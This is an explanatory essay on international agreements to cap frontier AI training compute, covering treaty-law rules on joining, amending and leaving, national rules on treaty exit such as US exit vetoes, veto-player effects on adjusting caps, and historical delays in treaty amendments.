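# Legislative Lock-In and Adaptability in an International AI Agreement

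## How states join, change and leave agreements

In an international agreement to limit advanced AI, governments would make promises to each other about which AI systems anyone in their countries may build. Proposals for such agreements mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, and the law that governs those agreements would also apply to one on AI.

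Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the amount of computation anyone in either country may use to train an AI system. A year later, developers have found training methods that need less computation, and they can now stay under the cap while building systems as capable as the ones that worried the negotiators. The officials who run the agreement want to lower the cap, but a new US president thinks the agreement was a mistake and wants to remove the cap altogether.

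Joining an agreement, amending it and leaving it are separate decisions with their own rules, though people often treat them as one. Each decision has an international side, which concerns what other governments may rely on, and a domestic side, which concerns who inside the state has the power to decide. A country can make joining hard and leaving easy, or the reverse.

The example is hypothetical, because as of early December 2026 no binding agreement between the leading AI states limits frontier AI. Fauchet (2026) called for one on 2 December in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The texts governments have signed so far deal with other matters. The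 Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, whose ten signatories include the United States, is about protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but they left the understanding out of every written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Experts expect the two countries' new AI dialogue to yield incident notification at most, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

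### What a cap on training counts

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of small arithmetic steps on specialised chips. One such step, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total over the whole training run is the model's training compute. (FLOP here counts operations. The similar-looking FLOPS is a speed, operations per second.) For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives

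training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A rule on dangerous AI has to separate the few systems it covers from the many it should leave alone, such as spam filters and student projects. Governments care about capability, but nobody can test a system's capability before it exists. Developers can estimate training compute in advance because they have to buy or rent the machines, and an inspector can, at least in principle, compare the estimate with the chips and the electricity. This is why rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they apply. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk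 above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. Both laws attach duties to models above the threshold, whereas a cap would forbid training them.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a compute cap and notes that it would not pause AI development even if governments set it below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving AI systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers need a third of the compute they needed the year before for the same result. After one year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow capabilities that required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and cut it again the year after.

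The cap may also have to rise. For the agreement he models, Finke envisions gradual increases, each made when a certain condition is met, such as approval by a council of experts. So an AI agreement needs a way to tighten the cap and a way to loosen it, and governments that favour one will often oppose the other.

### The international rules

The default rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Parties can override most of them in their own text, so the rules matter chiefly where negotiators forgot something or could not agree. The United States has never ratified the Convention. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, says that American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The report also cites testimony that the Senate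 disagrees on important points.

**Joining.** Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. A state can consent to it by signature, an exchange of documents, ratification or any other means the parties choose (Article 11). Ratification is the formal act by which a state tells the others that it accepts the treaty, usually by depositing a document. The parliamentary vote that newspapers often call ratification is an earlier, domestic step.

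A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 18). A government that signed a training cap and then allowed a training run far above it while its legislature was still debating would probably breach that duty. The parties can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and a state can normally stop doing so by notifying the others that it does not intend to join (Article 25). If the treaty has no rule on entry into force, it takes effect only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound (Article 24), so one slow legislature can delay it for all of them.

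**Amending.** Parties may amend a treaty by agreement (Article 39). If there are only two, each has a veto. If there are more, all have the right to take part in the negotiation, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it (Article 40). Suppose A, B and C have a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, and A and B accept a cut to 3 × 10²⁴ while C refuses. The lower cap then applies between A and B, but the old cap still applies between C and each of them. If D joins later without saying otherwise, the lower cap applies between D and both A and B, and the old cap applies between D and C.

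This works tolerably for a trade concession, which a state can grant to one partner and withhold from another, but badly for a cap. A developer in A cannot train a model that is small for B and large for C, so in practice A and B have restrained themselves while C has not, and they may well decide to wait for C instead. Article 41 also lets some of the parties modify the treaty among themselves, provided that the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties' rights stay intact and the change is compatible with the purpose of the treaty as a whole. Two states could probably use this provision to tighten the cap, but it is hard to see how they could use it to loosen one.

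The ordinary rules on consent also apply to amendments, so the Convention does not require a new ratification for each change. The parties could agree that signature is enough, or write a faster procedure into the treaty at the start, although their own constitutions may not allow it.

**Leaving.** A party can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the others consent (Article 54). If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, no party may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56). A withdrawing state leaves the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise (Article 44), so a president who objects only to the cap would also have to give up the inspections and incident reports.

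Negotiators can choose a different notice period. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a state outside the agreement acquires the chips for a training run at the limit and starts building, members need to be free of their obligations before the data centre is finished. Twelve months would give the remaining members longer to respond to a withdrawal or persuade the departing state to stay. The right choice depends on whether negotiators worry more about states outside the agreement or members leaving it.

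Treaty law also allows states to suspend or leave a treaty in exceptional circumstances. A serious breach by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position (Article 60), as a leading state's breach of an AI cap plausibly would. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do (Article 62). Finke suggests that a likely case would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. That seems doubtful, because this is one of the first things negotiators would foresee. Governments that sign an AI agreement because the technology moves fast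 will also struggle to argue that they did not foresee rapid technical progress.

### Who decides at home

The term "treaty" is narrower in US constitutional law than in international law. It covers only agreements made under Article II of the Constitution, which the president may ratify after two-thirds of the Senate has consented. As Mulligan explains, the United States makes most of its international commitments in other ways. A congressional-executive agreement is approved by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress through the normal legislative process. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote in either house. Americans call both of these executive agreements, and both bind the United States internationally just as an Article II treaty does. A political commitment has no legal force, and a government keeps it to protect its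 reputation or because it expects the other side to do the same.

The form also affects what happens later. A change to an Article II treaty normally goes back to the Senate, unless the text the Senate approved already lets officials or a treaty body make that kind of change. The Constitution has no express rule on leaving a treaty. The president in the example might therefore need 67 senators, if all 100 vote, to join a stricter agreement, and perhaps none to leave the present one.

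Other states divide the powers to join and leave agreements differently. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements, while the State Council, the central government, approves lesser ones. In the United Kingdom the government ratifies, but under an Act of 2010 it must first lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block ratification by repeated votes. The Act has no matching procedure for withdrawal. In the European Union the Council, where the member governments sit, concludes agreements, and for many important kinds it needs the European Parliament's consent. If an agreement also involves powers that the member states have kept, each of them normally ratifies it too. EU law already provides some limited adaptability,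 because the Council can authorise its negotiator in advance to accept certain later changes.

Other governments are not expected to know a state's domestic rules for joining and leaving treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty (Article 27). It also cannot get out of a treaty by showing that it joined in violation of its own rules, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance (Article 46). The convention has no equivalent provision for leaving. But a government can revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect (Article 68), so a legislature or court that objects has until the end of the notice period to make the government revoke it.

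### Too easy to abandon, too hard to correct

A government that accepts a cap immediately gives up work its developers would otherwise have done. The benefits come mostly later and depend on the other side staying in the agreement. If the next president can withdraw on short notice, a cautious partner will promise less or quietly prepare for the agreement to end. This is the argument for legislative entrenchment, which makes a commitment hard to undo by requiring the legislature's consent to join, change or leave it.

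The opposite danger is an agreement that stays in force but stops working. Fauchet, who wants global limits, expects any standard agreed now to need revisiting within a year or two. If governments cannot lower a cap in that time, it may permit the systems it was meant to stop, and if they cannot raise it, they forgo benefits after the danger has passed. Keeping a government in such an agreement also does not ensure that it complies. Finke argues that states' assessments of AI will probably change faster than their assessments in other fields, and that a signatory with too little room to act on a changed view becomes more likely to violate the agreement.

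The two dangers also affect each other. A government that cannot get a badly set cap corrected has more reason to leave. And as Finke observes, raising the cap far enough is equivalent to terminating the agreement. If the legislature must approve withdrawal but the executive may accept a new cap alone, a president who dislikes the agreement could effectively end it without the legislature by finding a partner willing to agree to a very high cap.

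## Legislative ratification and vetoes on exit

A legislature that votes on joining an agreement may have no say in leaving it. It can gain a say by requiring notice before an exit, refusing to fund it, or requiring its own consent. American presidents and Congresses have fought over treaty exits for decades, and foreign governments can learn from those fights how well each measure would protect them from a US exit.

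### Approval at entry only

If entry requires a legislative vote, a president cannot commit the country alone. A two-thirds vote in the Senate almost always requires support from both parties, so a treaty that passes will probably have supporters in both when the presidency changes hands, though the entry vote gives them no power to prevent withdrawal.

In the nineteenth century, US presidents usually withdrew from treaties with Congress's authorisation or on its instructions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). William McKinley's administration broke with this practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without Congress. Over the twentieth century, it became the norm for presidents to withdraw from treaties on their own.

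Only one challenge to the practice has reached the Supreme Court, *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Jimmy Carter, who was establishing relations with the government in Beijing, had announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan under its one-year notice clause. Congress had passed a statute asking to be consulted first, but it had not forbidden the exit. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial court held that Carter needed the legislature's approval, and the appeals court held that he did not. The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision and ordered the case dismissed. Four justices considered the dispute a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to settle. Justice Lewis Powell, the fifth vote for dismissal, thought the case premature because Congress had taken no formal action against the exit. He wrote that if it had,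 the Court would have had a duty to decide.

So the Court never ruled on who may end a treaty, and presidents have continued to end international agreements alone, "a few dozen" of them since *Goldwater*, according to *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (Koh, 2018). When 31 members of Congress sued over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a federal court dismissed that case too. Approval by both houses gives no better protection than approval by the Senate. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the president could lawfully leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, which both houses had approved, according to *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* (Klehm, 2020). The executive branch treats OLC opinions as binding on itself.

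The latest example is the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992. Donald Trump stated his intention to leave it in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, claiming authority under the Constitution and the laws, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*. He did not consult the Senate, and no other country has ever left the convention, as Lawfare noted the next month. Sue Biniaz, a former deputy climate envoy, and the law professor Jean Galbraith wrote in Just Security that the memorandum described withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to" UN bodies, and that the UN had not yet posted a formal notice from the United States. Under Article 25 of the convention, a state remains a party until a year after the UN receives its notice. A president who stops paying and attending gets most of the effect of an exit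 at once, and no rule about withdrawal applies to him.

A senior attorney at the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told AFP that the exit was illegal and that the group was considering its legal options. A suit would be hard to win. Biniaz and Galbraith give the mainstream legal view, which is that a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute has limited the power to withdraw. Neither limited that power in this case. In *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate Whether*, from Inside Climate News, the lawyer Michael Gerrard said that courts might again call the matter a political question, and that they might then treat rejoining the same way.

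Galbraith has argued that the Senate's consent to a treaty survives a president's exit, so a later president could rejoin it without a new vote, according to the Vermont Journal of Environmental Law's *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). Scientific American reported that other lawyers think the consent does not last forever. If Galbraith is right, a president could rejoin an AI agreement without winning over 67 senators again. That would help less with AI than with most subjects, because developers could use the gap to train the systems the cap was meant to prevent, and those systems would still exist after the country rejoined.

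### Notice before exit

A duty to notify the legislature gives lawmakers time to hold hearings, pass a prohibition or make the exit politically damaging, but it does not give them a veto.

Congress tried to restrict withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. In 2019 it required the president to notify Congress at least 120 days before telling the other parties that the United States would leave. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 21 May 2020 and said formal notice would follow the next day, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). The administration told Congress on the same day as the other parties. The exit took effect on 22 November, under the treaty's six-month notice clause.

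The United States probably left the treaty because the administration did not wait the 120 days. Had it waited, it could not have notified the other parties before 19 September, and the exit could not have taken effect before 19 March 2021. Joe Biden, who took office on 20 January, could then have kept the United States in the treaty by revoking the notice with a letter.

The OLC concluded in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) that the waiting period was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive authority to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy. Executive-branch lawyers had long maintained that a president could leave a treaty when Congress was silent, but the claim that Congress could not interfere even by passing a law seems to have been new. The opinion does not bind Congress or the courts, but no court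 has ruled on it.

Some members of Congress complained, but Congress took no action. Lawfare reported at the time that the treaty's supporters were looking for legal theories that would undo the exit or let Biden rejoin. In 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin, and Russia left later that year.

### A ban on spending

Congress can also forbid officials to spend public money on an exit. This puts pressure on the officials who would carry it out, because they can face prosecution if they knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided.

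A spending ban may not stop a president from sending a withdrawal notice, because a letter costs almost nothing. A ban can obstruct an exit that requires expensive work, such as bringing troops home, but leaving an AI agreement might save money because the government would stop paying for inspections. A president can also dispute the ban's constitutionality. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) opens with an imagined fight over NATO in which members of Congress point to a spending ban, and the executive branch replies that it conflicts with the president's exclusive powers as commander in chief and as the nation's representative abroad. A court would then have to answer the same constitutional question as it would under an outright prohibition on withdrawal.

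### Consent to exit

The strongest device is an exit veto, a rule that the executive may not leave a treaty without the legislature's approval. In section 1250A of the defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress forbade the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The section also bars spending on an unapproved exit and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days ahead. The treaty has a one-year notice period, so a president who obeyed the statute would need about eighteen months to withdraw.

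The NATO statute appears to be the first American law to bar a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in February 2026, no court had ruled on whether any such restriction is constitutional, and the Justice Department had not withdrawn its Open Skies opinion. A president who wanted to leave NATO could therefore still cite that opinion and ignore the statute.

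Somebody would then have to persuade a court to hear the case. The political-question doctrine would be less of an obstacle than it was in 1979, because Congress has now taken the kind of formal action that Powell found missing. The Supreme Court also held in 2012, in a dispute over how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, that courts can decide whether a statute unconstitutionally limits the president's foreign-policy powers.

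Standing would be harder to establish, because a plaintiff has to show a concrete personal injury, and an individual member of Congress has lost only a share in Congress's power. The House or Senate would have a better chance suing as a body. An early Senate version of section 1250A included a procedure for authorising such a suit, but negotiators left it out of the final text. Private plaintiffs challenging a NATO withdrawal might point to NATO visas or procurement rules that they depend on. An AI agreement could have even fewer plaintiffs, because ending a training cap would injure the public at large, which courts treat as too general a grievance, and developers would mostly gain. When it approves the agreement, Congress could address part of this problem by authorising each house to sue.

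If a court reached the merits, it would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 concurring opinion. On his view, a president who acts against an express prohibition can win only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot restrict. In 2015 the Court found one such power in foreign policy, the power to recognise foreign governments. Defenders of section 1250A can argue that the Constitution explicitly involves the Senate in making treaties but not in recognising governments, and that nobody claimed an exclusive power to leave treaties until 2020. The executive can argue that the country must speak with one voice abroad, and that presidents may dismiss officials whom the Senate confirmed. It can also point out that presidents have been leaving treaties on their own for a century, but Koh replies that Congress did not object to most of those exits, so they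 are weak evidence about an exit that it has forbidden. Most scholars seem to think that a president may leave a treaty unilaterally only where Congress has not prohibited it. The Congressional Research Service regards the outcome as uncertain, and that seems right.

A president might succeed in withdrawing even if the courts would eventually have ruled against him. Swaine explains in *International Foreign Relations Law* that the president's notice is valid internationally whatever the constitution requires. Once the notice takes effect, the country can return only by rejoining, which usually takes longer and may need a new vote. Swaine suggests that negotiators could set an earliest date for exits or require a departing government to state its legal authority. They could go further and agree that a notice without the required domestic approval has no effect, though each government would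 then have to judge the others' constitutional law.

An exit veto also does not stop a president from breaching an agreement without leaving it. The Congressional Research Service doubts that a court could make a president defend a NATO ally, even if it blocked withdrawal from the alliance. An American president under an AI exit veto might refuse to admit inspectors or quietly stop enforcing the cap against American developers. A president with enough support in Congress can also get an act passed that permits the exit or repeals the veto.

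Koh thinks exit should normally require as much legislative participation as entry did, which he calls the mirror principle. He argues that a president can strike better bargains if the other side knows that the next president cannot easily break them. His opponents answer that a country sometimes needs a "quick divorce", and that presidents will sign fewer agreements if they cannot get out. Speed could matter with AI, as in Finke's case of an outside state that starts building a data centre. But such an emergency is a reason to let the president suspend the cap for a limited time, and does not obviously justify letting him end the whole agreement alone.

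### Exit rules in other countries

In South Africa, a court enforced a parliamentary veto on exit. The government gave notice on 19 October 2016 that it would leave the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The South African constitution requires parliament's approval for joining most important treaties and, like the American one, has no rule on leaving. The opposition Democratic Alliance sued, and on 22 February 2017 the High Court ruled that since parliament had the power to bind the country to the treaty, only parliament could decide to end the obligation. It ordered the government to revoke the notice. The government complied but said it still meant to leave (Woolaver 2017, *Domestic and International Limitations on Treaty Withdrawal*).

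The judges had time to do this because the Rome Statute sets a one-year notice period. Under the four-month period that Finke recommends for an AI agreement, the exit would have taken effect three days before the judgment. A state that wants both a short notice period and an exit veto will need a faster court, or a treaty rule that the notice does not count until the legislature has voted.

In January 2017, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Miller* that ministers could not start the exit from the European Union without an act of Parliament. Parliament passed one in less than two months, and the government gave notice that March. The veto made Parliament take responsibility for the decision but hardly slowed it. The court's reasoning might not extend to an AI agreement, because it relied on EU law having become a source of British law and of rights for people in Britain. An agreement that limits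 a few very large training runs would change much less.

On paper, China already follows Koh's mirror principle, since the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on both joining and leaving. But the Communist Party controls who sits on the committee, and the party's own leaders would decide whether to leave an AI agreement, so it is hard to imagine the committee refusing them. The rule may well restrain a ministry that wants to end an important agreement by itself, and a formal decision could give foreign governments a little warning. American negotiators would still learn more about whether China will stay from its leaders' interest in the agreement than from the committee's vote. A legislative veto on American exit would therefore give China an assurance that it could not offer in the same form, and American negotiators might reasonably ask for something else in exchange,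 such as more intrusive inspections.

*Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2019) is the widest comparison, covering the rules of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013. It shows that parliaments have become more involved in making treaties over the long term, although many countries also let the executive conclude some binding agreements without parliament, usually under significant restrictions. Limits on withdrawal are more recent. According to Swaine, the survey describes the number of countries that require parliament's involvement as growing substantially over four decades. Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Chile have explicit rules, and in many more countries lawyers infer a restriction from the rules on entry or from court decisions. The survey does not test whether governments obey these rules, so a negotiator cannot use it to judge how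 effective an exit veto would be.

Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, found in data on 108 countries that the wish to make promises more believable explains little about why states adopt such rules. Most countries still have the type of system that they inherited from a colonial power or borrowed from a Western European model. They point out that an inherited rule could still make a country's promises more reliable, but they also give reasons to doubt how much foreign partners can learn from a politically difficult approval vote. A leader may win such a vote and still intend to cheat if cheating brings large gains quickly, and partners can't learn from the vote what the next leader wants. Both problems would be serious for an AI agreement, where a single secret training run might be worth a great deal.

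### The same vetoes apply to amendments

The senators who can stop a president from leaving an agreement can usually also stop him from improving it, because treaty amendments normally need the Senate's approval. The Constitution has no separate rule for amendments, so this requirement rests on long practice. In 1997 the Senate insisted on voting even on which countries belonged to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

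The exception for changes that the Senate allowed in advance can be narrow. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let a joint commission change the treaty's detailed protocol as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Other changes required the full amendment procedure. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, officials could change the forms that developers fill in but could not cut the cap from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new method of counting operations would be a harder case, because it could have the same effect as a new cap.

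The Senate has also tried to stop presidents from making such a change by calling it an interpretation. When it approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added the condition that the United States would interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time. Congress has also passed statutes that restrict a president's ability to modify treaties alone, according to the Congressional Research Service.

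The political scientist George Tsebelis worked out the general consequences of vetoes in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, so a change can happen only if every veto player prefers it to the current policy. Adding a veto player can reduce the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but can never expand it.

How hard a cap is to change depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are, as well as on how many veto players there are. Suppose the American president wants a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the Chinese leadership wants 10²⁵, and each prefers caps closer to its own choice. If the current cap is 10²⁶, both governments can agree to lower it. If it is between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, they can't agree on any change, because one of them would object to a move in either direction. Now suppose a change also needs the approval of two-thirds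 of the Senate, and the senator whose vote would complete the two-thirds wants 10²⁶. The range in which the cap can't change then runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, so a cap of 10²⁶ stays in place although both governments want to cut it. If she had wanted 3 × 10²⁴, which is between the two governments' choices, her veto would have made no difference.

This argument applies whether or not the current cap is a good one. The same vetoes that stop a reckless president from raising a safe cap will stop a careful president from lowering a dangerous one. With AI, the vetoes preserve only the number, while the systems allowed under it become more capable every year. The veto players may come to want a lower cap as this happens, but it could not be lowered until the most reluctant of them agreed.

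Copying section 1250A into an AI agreement would also make leaving easier than amending. A president can leave NATO with an act of Congress, which takes a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate. Tightening a cap in the AI agreement would take 67 senators if the Senate insisted on its treaty power. Thirty-four senators could then block any amendment, and the president might find it easier to assemble 60 who prefer no agreement to a bad one.

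A stricter exit veto, requiring the same two-thirds vote to leave as to amend, would close that route, but it would also weaken the president's bargaining position somewhat. Without an exit veto, he can threaten to leave unless reluctant senators accept a lower cap, and those who value the agreement may give in. Under the stricter veto, they can refuse and the old cap stays in force.

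## How long treaty amendments take, and how far AI moves meanwhile

An amendment can take ten years or more even if no government objects to it. Parties normally change a treaty's main text by explicit acceptance. Under this rule, each state takes the change through its own domestic procedure and then accepts it, usually by ratification. The change binds no one until enough states have accepted it.

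### Where the time goes

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally required states to protect nuclear material only during international transport, not in power plants or domestic storage. In 1999 several parties called for an amendment, according to Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. After six years of expert meetings and conferences, the parties adopted a text on 8 July 2005. Adoption settles an amendment's wording but does not impose new duties on states.

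Domestic approval came next, and in the United States it took ten years. *Obama Signs Nuclear Security Legislation* (Reif, 2015) recounts that George W. Bush's administration sent the amendment to the Senate in September 2007, and the Senate approved it a year later by a wide margin. But the amendment also required each state to criminalize certain acts. That took an ordinary statute, and Barack Obama's administration did not send Congress a draft until March 2010. The House passed versions in 2012 and 2013. The Senate did not, largely because two leaders of its Judiciary Committee disagreed about whether the Justice Department should be able to seek the death penalty and wiretaps in such cases. The House then attached the text to a surveillance bill, which Obama signed on 2 June 2015. The United States deposited its ratification on 31 July, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016).

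In total, ratification came almost 121 months after adoption. The Senate took 12 of those months to approve the amendment itself, and Congress spent 63 on the statute. A lower cap on AI training could be delayed in the same way if it needed a new statute to bind private developers, because any member of Congress with a grievance about enforcement could hold up the statute without opposing the cap.

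Two-thirds of the parties then had to accept the amendment. By February 2015 only 84 states had done so, according to Reif. Nicaragua supplied the 102nd acceptance, the last one required, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May*, and the amendment entered into force 30 days later. Even then it bound only the states that had accepted it. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 136 parties, fewer than the 152 states that already belonged to the convention in 2016. So an amendment takes effect later for states that accept it after it enters into force, and never for states that don't accept it.

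### Seven amendments

The table gives the time from adoption to entry into force for this amendment and six others. It leaves out the years of proposal and negotiation beforehand.

| Amendment | Adopted | Entered into force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 26.5 |
| International Monetary Fund, board reform | 15 December 2010 | 26 January 2016 | 61 |
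| Kyoto Protocol, Doha Amendment | 8 December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | 97 |
| Nuclear-material convention | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | 130 |
| London Protocol, marine geoengineering | 18 October 2013 | Not by end of 2025 | 146 and rising |
| London Protocol, carbon dioxide exports | 30 October 2009 | Not by end of 2025 | 194 and rising |
| Basel Convention, Ban Amendment | 22 September 1995 | 5 December 2019 | 290 |

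The Kigali Amendment is the fastest case, taking effect 26.5 months after adoption. It brought hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It needed only 20 ratifications and met that condition on 17 November 2017, thirteen months after adoption, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017). The remaining delay came from the amendment's text, which set 1 January 2019 as the earliest start. Negotiators had spent seven years on the amendment before it was adopted, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016).

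The low threshold let the amendment take effect without the two largest economies. According to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019), 65 countries had ratified it by then, not including the United States or China. China accepted it in June 2021. The US Senate consented in September 2022, and the amendment took effect for the United States the following January, more than six years after adoption. The absence of major economies is tolerable with refrigerants, because every country that cuts its own emissions does some good. A lower AI cap would achieve almost nothing if it bound 65 countries but neither of the two countries that lead AI development.

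An amendment to the International Monetary Fund's founding articles needs the acceptance of three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 17 percent, so no amendment can enter into force without it. The 2010 reform, which made every seat on the executive board elective, therefore waited until Congress approved it in December 2015. Negotiators of an AI agreement could also require certain leading states to accept any amendment, but everyone would then wait for the slowest of them. If they don't require this, an amendment can enter into force without the states that matter most.

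Governments can also disagree about how many acceptances an amendment needs. The Basel Convention controls trade in hazardous waste, and its Ban Amendment prohibits exports from richer countries to poorer ones. The convention required acceptance by three-fourths of the parties but did not specify whether to count parties at the time of adoption or at the time of counting acceptances. In 2004 UN lawyers chose current membership, according to advice on the Basel Convention website. With 159 parties, that meant 120 acceptances, and the requirement would rise as more states joined. In 2011, sixteen years after adoption, the parties agreed to use the 1995 membership instead. They still needed 17 more acceptances, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Croatia provided the last of the required 66 only in 2019, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts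 efforts* (2019).

Under the London Protocol, which restricts dumping at sea, the number of acceptances an amendment needs still rises with membership. The 2009 amendment would let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under another country's seabed, once two-thirds of the parties accept it. The Protocol has grown from 37 parties in 2009 to 56, according to Zero Emissions Platform's *From barrier to enabler*, so the number of acceptances required has risen from 25 to 38. Fifteen states had accepted by December 2025. The 2013 amendment, which covers deliberate interventions in the ocean such as adding iron to feed plankton, had nine acceptances in 2025, according to *Marine geoengineering*, a page from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Without waiting for that amendment, the parties adopted frameworks in October 2026 for assessing research into three such techniques, according to PortNews's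 *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026).

Governments can also act on an amendment before it binds them. In 2019 the London Protocol's parties agreed that states could apply the export amendment provisionally, and by late 2025 states had given notice of 11 bilateral arrangements for moving carbon dioxide. The Doha Amendment set emission targets for 2013 to 2020 but entered into force on the last day of that period, according to the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020). Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) called its entry into force mostly symbolic, but also reported that the 37 countries with targets had cut emissions by 25.3 percent by 2018, more than the required 18 percent.

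So when states already want to make a change, they can act on it before the amendment legally takes effect. This helps less with an AI cap, because governments may not want to lower theirs before their rivals do. Climate Home News also notes that Japan, Russia and Canada refused to take part in the Doha targets.

### How typical these delays are

These seven cases are well known, some of them because they were slow, so they cannot give an average for amendments in general. The median delay is 97 months for the five amendments that entered into force. The two unfinished London Protocol amendments must also be counted, which raises the median to 130 months no matter when they enter into force.

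A proper study of delay would track every amendment adopted under explicit acceptance, including those that never entered into force. The large counts available cover environmental treaties and measure how often parties amend them, not how long amendments take. Of 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015, 335 have provisions on how to amend them. Parties amended these agreements 1.42 times on average and the others 0.10 times, probably partly because negotiators write amendment rules into treaties they expect to change. Slightly more than half of the amendment procedures let any single party block adoption.

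A few members can delay a protocol that needs every member's acceptance, even when others approve it quickly. NATO's members signed the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden on 5 July 2022, and the US Senate approved them on 3 August. But all 30 members had to accept them, and Turkey and Hungary delayed, so Sweden joined only in March 2024.

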